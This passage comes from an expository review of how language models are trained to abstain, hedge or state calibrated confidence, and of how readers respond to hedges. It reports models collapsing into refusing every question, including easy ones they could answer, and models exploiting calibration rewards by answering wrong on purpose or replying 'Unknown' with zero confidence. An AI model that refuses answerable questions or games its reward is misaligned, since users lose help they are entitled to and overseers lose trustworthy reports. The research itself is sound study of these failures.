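From memory, the model trained with the ternary reward gave 28 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the untrained model, and only one or two fewer right answers. The R-Tuning model gave 5 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the ternary reward declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the one trained with the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong.

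Wei and colleagues also tried adding labels to the ternary reward. They labeled a question as unknown if none of 256 answers sampled before training was right. On those questions, a refusal earned 1 and any other response earned −1. The net score with documents fell from 37 to 33. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model's knowledge changed, a problem that standard refusal-aware fine-tuning also has.

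### Choosing the threshold through the reward

A developer can make the model more or less cautious by raising or lowering the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and r for an abstention, the earlier payoff rule, (L + a)/(1 + L), with L = 1 and a = r, gives an answer threshold of (1 + r)/2. The threshold is 25% when r is −0.5, 50% when r is 0 and 75% when r is 0.5.

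Wei and colleagues trained with all three rewards for abstaining. With documents, the share of questions the model declined rose with the reward, as intended, from 15% at −0.5 to 24% at 0 and 34% at 0.5. They prefer 0 because it gave the best net score. But net score counts an abstention as 0, so it favours the model trained with that value. If an abstention counts as half a point instead, the model trained with 0.5 scores about 52 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.

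In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested four values of the reward for declining medical questions. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They trained two small models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion, on about 8,000 questions. Each cell below gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined.

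| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, four options | – | 47 / 53 / – | 67.5 / 32.5 / – |
| No training, with "I don't know" | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When abstaining earns −0.5, the threshold equals the 25% chance that a blind guess among four options is correct. A blind guess also earns −0.5 on average, so a model with any knowledge does better to answer. Neither model abstained, as the formula predicts.

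At 0.3, Qwen's errors fell to 10.3%, from 32.5% when it had no way to decline, and its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 48%. Much of the apparent improvement disappears when the comparison is with the untrained model that could choose "I don't know". Compared with that model, training removed 17 errors and 17 correct answers per 100 questions, so it was worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. At 0, training removed about 10 correct answers per 100 questions and almost no errors.

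The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by 10 points. Qwen's fall in errors at an abstention reward of 0.3 is too big to be luck, but the differences between its accuracy at −0.5, −0.25 and 0 could be. When abstaining earned 0, Granite still answered about a fifth of the questions and got around 70% of those right. That is above the 65% threshold for a reward of 0.3, so Granite should have kept answering those questions at that reward, but it declined everything.

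### A separate model for each error penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the penalty for errors instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, so the confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ). They first tested whether instructions alone were enough, telling 11 leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem would lose up to 100 points and "I don't know" would lose none. The models still almost never abstained.

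They then trained six copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one for each penalty, on puzzles in which some islanders always lie and the others always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right, declined 19.5%, and got most of the remaining 3% wrong. It declined about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones.

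With a penalty of 10, the model was declining around 90% of even the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but it later returned to answering most of them. It ended up declining about 40% of all puzzles, with fewer than 1% wrong. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle and did not recover.

No model was best for every use. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the models with no penalty for errors, the one trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle. When the penalty was 20 points per error, it averaged −2.36, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56. A developer who serves both students and doctors may therefore need two models.

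The researchers also used refusals to pass puzzles between models, a method they call cascading. The most cautious model gets each puzzle first. If it declines, the puzzle goes to the model trained with the next lower penalty, and so on down to the one that always answers. This gave 88.1% right answers with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle. But it also gave 11.5% wrong answers, not far below the 15% from the always-answering model alone, because nearly every puzzle eventually got an answer. Users benefit from knowing which model answered, since the most cautious model was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, and the least cautious about 84%.

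A system can also ask the same model a declined question again. For the model trained with a penalty of 1, allowing up to 64 attempts and stopping at the first answer raised the share of questions it answered correctly from 77.5% to 92.5%, while its errors rose to about 7%. About 79% of the extra answers were right, which is well above the model's 50% threshold but too low for a drug dose. Repeated attempts probably help more with puzzles than with specialist facts, because a model can find a better line of reasoning on a second try. If it never learned the hemin dose, asking again mainly gives it more chances to guess.

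### Collapse into constant refusal

Granite and the puzzle model with a penalty of 20 both ended up declining every question. *KARL* (2026) reports the same failure with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and refusals, and these groups dominated what the model learned about abstaining. Once all the replies in a group were refusals, their rewards were identical, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

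Training on hard questions can also make a model refuse easy ones. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of questions it mostly got right and questions it mostly got wrong, chosen so that answering all of them lost points on average. The first token of each reply committed the model to answering or refusing. They then measured how likely the model was to answer 500 other questions that it could answer well.

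Within ten training steps, the median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but changed nothing else, and the probability stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three repetitions.

The decision to answer depends on parameters that all the questions share, so training on hard questions makes the model more likely to refuse easy ones too. The penalty for drifting from the starting version should counteract this, but both the penalty's effect and the signal from the rewards weaken as the model stops answering, so it gets stuck. If p is now the probability of answering, both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.008 when p is 0.008. A model with 7 billion parameters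 collapsed just as quickly and took more than 6,000 steps to start answering again.

A developer can easily miss this collapse because the average reward rises during it, from a negative number when the model answers everything towards 0 when it answers nothing. The developer therefore has to track coverage as well as reward.

The theory also suggests that a model is at risk of collapsing into refusal when answering every question would earn less on average than refusing every question. Jha and colleagues' results fit this well. Before training, Granite would have earned an average of −0.06 per question by always answering. It declined 7% of questions when the reward for abstaining was lower than that, at −0.25, but 78% when the reward was 0 and 100% when it was 0.3. Qwen would have earned 0.35 by always answering, more than any of the four rewards for abstaining, and it never collapsed.

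When refusals become common, GRPO can cancel the size of the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight replies are refusals worth 0 and the eighth is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. The developer may have chosen a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is 90% sure, but in these groups the threshold is effectively 50%. TruthRL is unaffected because its penalty of 1 already sets the threshold at 50%.

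Che and colleagues propose removing the decision to decline from training. Their model answers every question and reports a probability, and software then applies the threshold. Their experiments on collapse used two models from one family and training mixtures designed to cause collapse, so they are better evidence of how collapse happens than of how often it does.

### Too few refusals to learn from

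The opposite failure occurs when a model hardly ever refuses, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies that the model produces. Jha and colleagues gave Granite an "I don't know" option on open-ended mathematics problems, and the model used it on 0.03% of them. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain a refusal. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model declined none of the problems, although it got a third of them wrong.

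To address this, they first fine-tuned the model with a random 30% of the training answers replaced by "I don't know". They then applied reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5. The table compares this version with the others.

| Granite on mathematics | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, with "I don't know" | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | **66%** | 34% | 0% |
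| Random refusals first | 35% | **26%** | 39% |
| Refusals on the model's own errors first | 21% | 34% | 44% |

Jha and colleagues point out that the model with random refusals made half as many errors as the untrained one. But compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, it gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones. It would be the better of these two only if a wrong answer did almost four times as much harm as a right answer did good.

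Surprisingly, random labels worked better than labels based on the model's own mistakes, which R-Tuning uses, probably because the mistake-based labels produced too many refusals. Granite got so many problems wrong that after fine-tuning on its own errors it declined about 60% of them, and later training could not correct this. When abstaining earned a reward of 0, this version declined 96%. The researchers suggest keeping refusals to 10–30% of the fine-tuning examples.

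Practice in answering was the useful preparation for the search agents. Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal, which should make the agent answer whenever it is more than 5% sure. An agent without preparation learned to decline 99.9% of questions, partly because refusing is much easier than a long search. GRPO's reward scaling probably contributed too. In a group of 16 replies with 15 wrong answers, a lone refusal gets the same advantage whether it earns a reward of 0.05 or 1. An agent first fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches declined only 24% of questions, even with a refusal reward of 0.2.

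### Questions of unequal difficulty

With a fixed reward for refusals, a model gets the same reward for declining an easy question as for declining a hard one. For example, it gets 0 whether it declines to name the capital of France or admits that it doesn't know an obscure dose. Two methods from 2026 vary the incentive with the question.

Zhang and colleagues' method for search agents, AWA-RL, first measures how often an agent trained without abstention answers each training question correctly. If that share is p, a refusal earns 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Shares below 5% count as 5%. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.02 on a question the agent gets right 90% of the time and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. Answering has the higher expected reward when p > 1 − p^γ, which gives a threshold of 50% at γ = 1, 38% at γ = 0.5 and about 25% at γ = 0.2. The method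 therefore still has a single threshold, but the gap between the expected rewards for answering and refusing grows faster on either side of it than it would with a fixed refusal reward. A second adjustment lowers the reward for refusing when the agent refuses more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

The table shows averages over three sets of questions that require several searches, for agents fine-tuned on successful searches first.

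| Reward for refusing | Right | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

With γ = 0.2, the agent gave about 2 fewer right answers and about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the agent that hardly ever refused. It also gave 4 more right answers than the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2, with slightly higher selective accuracy. The advantage is smaller for more cautious agents, as the last two rows show. AWA-RL also prevented the collapse in agents without preparation, which declined 25% of questions with γ = 0.2. All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters.

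AWA-RL needs an extra round of testing before training, and its estimates of p can go out of date. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids both problems by using the replies GRPO already samples. It calculates p as the share of attempted answers in a group that are right, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each refusal. In the group of eight replies to the hemin question, two of the five attempts were right, so p is 0.4 and the advantage of a refusal rises from 0.16 to 0.36. In the easier group, with four right answers and one wrong one, p is 0.8 and the advantage of a refusal falls from −0.54 to −1.14.

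TIAR adds its correction after GRPO has calculated the advantages, so those of right and wrong answers stay the same. It would be simpler to make 1 − 2p the reward for refusing and calculate the advantages from that. But a higher reward for refusals also raises the group's average, which reduces the advantage of right answers. In the hemin group, it would drop from 1.44 to 1.32. This would happen on hard questions, where right answers are rare and most useful for training. When Pan and colleagues tried this simpler method, accuracy fell by 0.8 points and the quality of abstention hardly changed.

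The idea is neat, but the evidence for it is weak. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 CRAG questions and tested on the 31 parts of AbstentionBench. Their main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of the model's refusals that were correct with the share of questions it should have declined that it did decline. TIAR scored higher than the plain ternary reward on 17 of the 31 parts. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well by chance about a third of the time. The abstract also reports that TIAR scored best in five of six categories, but this includes ties and counts a win with either of two models. Each result comes from a single training run. AbstentionBench also mostly tests faulty or unanswerable questions, so TIAR's value for gaps in knowledge is largely untested.

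### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

All these rewards treat refusals as equally good. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for explaining why it cannot answer. It trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, about 30% of which are unanswerable because a condition is missing or contradictory. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and correctly identifying what is wrong with the question earns another 0.7. A second small model checks the explanation against a reference. On an answerable problem, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1.

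Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples, some of them refusals with explanations. On their own test, the finished model declined 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9% for the original model, and correctly explained the fault in 55%, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, and it wrongly declined 20% of them, up from 19%.

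Several further runs each left out one part of the training. Without the fine-tuning stage, the model still declined 65% of unanswerable questions but explained the fault in only 8.5%. When trained only on answerable questions, it declined just 4% of the unanswerable ones. Without a penalty for wrongful refusals, it declined 36% of the answerable questions.

The penalty that controls over-abstention here would cause problems on specialist questions. It is based on the assumption that the model should be able to solve every answerable problem, so refusing one is penalised more than answering it wrongly. This training would help a doctor who asks how many milligrams of hemin to draw up but leaves out the patient's weight. But if the question is complete and the model doesn't know the dose, the same rewards favour making one up.

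## Hedging and stated confidence as alternatives to refusal

The rewards described in the last section train a model to either answer or decline, so when an answer is 60% likely to be right, the model either states it as if it were certain or withholds it. The model can instead give the answer along with its confidence and let the reader decide whether to rely on it.

Suppose a solicitor asks a model how long a person has to sue for libel in England. The limit is normally one year, compared with six for breach of an ordinary contract. If the model replies that it is probably one year but could be six, the solicitor can quickly check the answer in the Limitation Act, whereas "I don't know" gives them no answer to check.

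One hedged reply can also serve readers with different stakes. A law student can use an answer given with 60% confidence, while a client who could lose a claim over an error can ignore it. If the model declines instead, the developer has chosen one confidence threshold for both.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate how many correct answers a model withholds when it abstains to reduce errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published tests, it still withheld about 28%. The share of correct answers withheld fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

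They therefore propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations, and treating a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. They argue that this removes the trade-off between avoiding errors and being useful, which seems too strong. A wrong drug dose is still wrong when hedged, and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer. Hedging moves the decision from the developer to the reader, which is an improvement only when the reader can make it.

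### Informative and empty hedges

A hedge is informative if it changes with the chance that the answer is right. Checking this requires more than one reply, so the table includes a second question, on which the model's confidence is much higher.

| Type of reply | Libel claim (60% likely to be right) | Contract claim (95% likely to be right) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | "One year." | "Six years." |
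| Informative hedge | "Probably one year, about 60%. It could be six." | "Six years, about 95%." |
| Blanket disclaimer | "One year, but I can make mistakes, so consult a solicitor." | "Six years, but I can make mistakes, so consult a solicitor." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | "Six years." |

A reader could tell from the informative hedge which answer needs checking, even without seeing the time limits. The two disclaimers are identical, so the reader has to check both answers or neither. Abstention also separates the two questions, but it withholds the one-year limit, which was correct.

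If a model attaches the same 60% confidence to every answer, users can't tell which answers are more likely to be right, even if the model is well calibrated. Training therefore has to make stated confidence both match the success rate and vary between questions.

### The Brier score

The usual way to train this is to have the model state the probability q that each answer is right and to penalise it by the Brier score, (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the penalty for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

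| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | **0.24** |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Suppose a model states confidence q in an answer and receives a penalty of (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. If the penalty were instead the distance between q and a, a model with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.48 for stating 60%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

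The Brier score rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, even if its answer is wrong. A model that says the time limit for suing for libel is 400 years, with a stated confidence of 0%, receives no penalty.

### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove this loophole by adding a point for being right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

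a − (q − a)².

An honest model's average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance, which is the theorem behind RLCR. If the model gives "one year" a 60% chance and "six years" 30%, its average reward is 0.36 for answering "one year" and 0.09 for "six years", while a deliberately wrong answer gets 0.

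The theorem extends to other proper scoring rules if they are bounded, meaning that the penalty has a maximum. The logarithmic score is unbounded. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence scores negative infinity. The table compares average rewards when the model reports its confidence honestly.

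| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | RLCR | One point for being right, plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | **0.81** | **0.57** |

In the last column, a model that is 60% sure of its answer scores higher by deliberately answering wrong than by trying to answer correctly. A larger reward for right answers lowers the confidence above which trying is the better choice, but never to zero. The reward would have to be about 7.9 points to make trying the better choice for an answer with a 0.1% chance of being right, and about 14.8 points for one with a one-in-a-million chance.

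Models learn to exploit these rewards. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards on questions that require combining several passages, with some of the passages removed. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
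|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | **43%** | **21%** |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right answers plus log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Brier term doubled, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%. The model therefore lost a larger share of its correct answers on hard questions than on easy ones, and some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who weights calibration too heavily could lose correct answers mainly on specialist questions, with little change in accuracy on common ones. The effect also depends on the data, since the doubled term had almost no effect on one set of mathematics problems but cut accuracy to nearly zero on another.

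Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the answer threshold. The same question could appear in many exams, each with its own threshold t, where a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Stating 60% confidence amounts to answering in every exam with a threshold below 60% and declining in the others. If the reward is any weighted average of the exam scores, the model can't gain by overstating its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose. With weights of 2(1 − t), the average is the RLCR reward. Training a model to state its confidence is thus like training it to decide when to decline for every user's threshold at once, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues needed a separate model for each penalty.

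Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions of the same kind, then tested it on new questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. "Error" in the table is the expected calibration error. The classifier is a second large model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Error, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | Error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
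|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | **63.0%** | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, plus classifier | **63.0%** | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | **0.03** | **56.2%** | **0.21** | **0.68** |

RLCR made the model's confidence almost exactly right on the task it was trained on, while lowering accuracy by about one point. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a summary for general readers, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, but that figure applies to the familiar task. On new tasks, the error was a little under half that of ordinary training, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 points, about as bad as Model D in the earlier calibration example. A lawyer who used such a model on subjects outside its training could not take a stated confidence of 90%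 at face value.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Fine-tuning on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR lowered these errors further, to 0.08 and 0.18, but also lowered accuracy on the other subjects from 51% to 44%.

Part of the gain comes from the model analyzing its own uncertainty in writing before it states a number. Without this analysis, the error on new tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

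A model's stated confidence levels can still be inconsistent with each other. On unfamiliar tasks, when the researchers sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the model's confidence in those answers often added up to more than 100%. A user who asks the same question twice could be told that the time limit is one year, with 70% confidence, and then that it is six years, with 60% confidence.

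### Training only the stated confidence

The log score works if the model cannot change its answer to suit the score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its answer, which is then fixed, and add a confidence from 0 to 10, which is all the reward affects. The method caps the penalty by treating 0 and 10 as slightly less than certain. Damani and colleagues warn that training for calibration alone can teach a model to be wrong on purpose, but fixing the answer prevents this.

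They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA and then tested it on two subjects that the training did not cover.

| Test | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63% → 63% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 51% → 52% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 69% → 72% |

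Before training, the model's confidence on medical questions was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on trivia alone raised its AUROC on these questions to 0.66, which is somewhat useful but still low for medical decisions. Yona and colleagues calculated that even at an AUROC of 0.71, a strict error limit would mean losing half the right answers. Comparing several sampled answers without this training gave an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, so part of the benefit of training is getting a similar signal from a single reply.

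Rewarding Doubt suits a developer who is satisfied with a model's answers and wants only to add a stated confidence to them. RLCR can improve the answers and the stated confidence together. The experiments on both methods used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how large the gains would be in a leading assistant.

### Confidence in words

Assistants usually express doubt in words, and a long answer may need a different hedge for each claim. An early approach, LACIE (2024), trained a model's wording using a second model that acted as the listener and judged how confident each answer sounded. Tan and colleagues mention a more direct way to extend the log score to long answers, in which the model states its confidence in each sentence and the reward depends on whether that sentence is correct.

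*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the consistency of a model's replies to decide how to express uncertainty. The method samples several replies, checks how many contradict each claim, and uses a fixed table to convert the result into a phrase that conveys the level of uncertainty. It then fine-tunes the model on replies with these phrases added. The method leaves the claims unchanged, while the standard version of HALT deletes doubtful ones.

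This kind of training aims for faithful wording, which matches the model's internal confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Yona and colleagues consider faithfulness a more realistic goal than detecting every error, because it only requires a model to detect its own uncertainty. If the model gives the same wrong deadline in every sample, however, faithful wording will present it as certain, and a client who misses the deadline as a result will be harmed as much as by any other error. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

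By default, models' hedges do not reliably match their confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared how decisive each claim sounded with how confident the model was in it. The measure penalised both too much and too little hedging, and the models of the time scored poorly.

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so a reader could learn what the model means by it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets. For each sentence containing a hedge, they sampled more replies to the same question and measured the model's confidence as the share of replies that did not contradict the sentence. They treated the average confidence for each phrase as its meaning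 and used it to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase.

The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within one dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. A reader who has learned what "probably" means from GPT-5's answers in one subject may therefore misjudge it in another.

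The order of the phrases from least to most confident looked more stable across datasets, but much of this stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the average correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With these models, a reader can learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but not much from the choice of hedge.

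Readers also interpret the same wording differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes example sentences that five people rated for confidence from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" received scores from 45 to 65, and a sentence beginning "The general consensus is that" received 60 to 80. Stating confidence as a number avoids this spread, though it can suggest more precision than the model has.

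### What readers do with a hedge

A hedge is useful only if it changes what people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw an AI search engine's answers, four right and four wrong, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the internet. In two of the AI groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

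| Group | People | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 104 | 81% | 64% |
| AI, general hedges | 94 | 78% | 68% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 92 | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 114 | 58% | **74%** |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. General hedges had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. People who read the general hedges more often attributed the doubt to conflicting information or a hard question, while those who read "I'm not sure" more often attributed it to the AI's limits.

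The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so any reason to trust it less was useful. An exploratory breakdown supports this explanation. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would make its readers slightly less accurate. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to hedges, but it does not show what hedges would achieve if they were placed on the answers most likely to be wrong.

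The group without AI gives a rough idea of what would happen if the assistant declined. On questions the AI got wrong, this group answered 65% correctly, compared with 52% for people who saw a first-person hedge and 33% for people who saw no hedges. On questions the AI got right, the figures were 78%, 89% and 88.5%. By this comparison, a hedged answer is better than a refusal only when its chance of being right is above roughly 53%. That threshold is uncertain, and it applies to questions people can research themselves. Part of the harm of a wrong answer is that it stops people from looking further. Of the people without AI, 93% said they had based their answers on their own searches, compared with only 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

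Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well models' answers convey their confidence to readers. The 301 participants, most of them without specialist training, read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60 when they read the models' normal explanations, and they overestimated the reliability of the multiple-choice answers. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

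The researchers then had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They showed participants these versions regardless of the models' confidence, then kept only the cases in which the wording matched that confidence. In these cases, people judged the reliability of the answers better. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer, their choices were no more accurate. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not noticeably better at judging the model.

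Newer experiments suggest that the form of a warning can also work against its purpose. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without improving their ability to detect errors. Marking it on the relations between parts of an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that risk warnings made people trust AI less for health information but did not make them feel more able to decide when to use it (3.85 out of 5 with warnings, 3.97 without).

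### When a hedge is enough

A solicitor can use an answer that is 60% likely to be right because they know where to check it. A person without legal training can sometimes use one too, if some course of action is safe whichever answer is right. For example, if an assistant says the time limit for a libel claim is probably one year but could be six, the person can start the claim within a year. The hedge protects them because it names the alternative. If the assistant says only "Probably six years, but I'm not sure", the person has no reason to hurry and may lose the claim by waiting two years.

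A hedge can also protect non-experts if they have time to check the answer and a source they can understand, as Kim and colleagues' participants did. In that case, the assistant should give its confidence as a number or say "I'm not sure", and tell them what to look up. A disclaimer on every answer is a poor substitute, because people cannot check everything and may stop noticing the disclaimers.

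Refusal is most justified when the reader can neither check the answer nor act safely on an uncertain one. A relative caring for someone with porphyria who reads "probably 10 milligrams per kilogram, about 60% sure" cannot check that dose, and may remember it without the stated confidence. The assistant should leave out the number and refer them to the hospital pharmacist or the specialist treating the patient. If the pharmacist were asking, the assistant could reasonably give the same dose with its stated confidence. An assistant often cannot tell who is asking, so for a question about a dose it should assume that the reader cannot check the answer unless the conversation shows otherwise.

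## Whether trained abstention carries over to specialist questions

Abstention matters most on specialist questions, but developers mostly train it on trivia, school mathematics and exam questions. These come with answer keys, so a program can grade the replies. Hardly anyone has written answer keys for the questions that doctors, solicitors, engineers and researchers ask at work.

To decline a question about the drug hemin after training on trivia, a model has to carry over its ability to detect its own uncertainty, its confidence threshold for answering and its way of wording a refusal. It must be able to detect uncertainty about a dose as well as about a footballer's birthplace. A doctor may also need a higher threshold than a quiz player does, and a more informative reply than "I don't know".

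A model's ability to judge whether its answers are reliable carries over only partly to specialist questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence on trivia, and its stated confidence was less informative on medical exams than on new trivia. An abstention threshold calibrated on general questions also loses its guarantee in a new domain. Jha and colleagues instead trained and tested their model on medical exam questions, so their results do not show how it would handle questions from a hospital ward.

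### Faulty questions and missing knowledge

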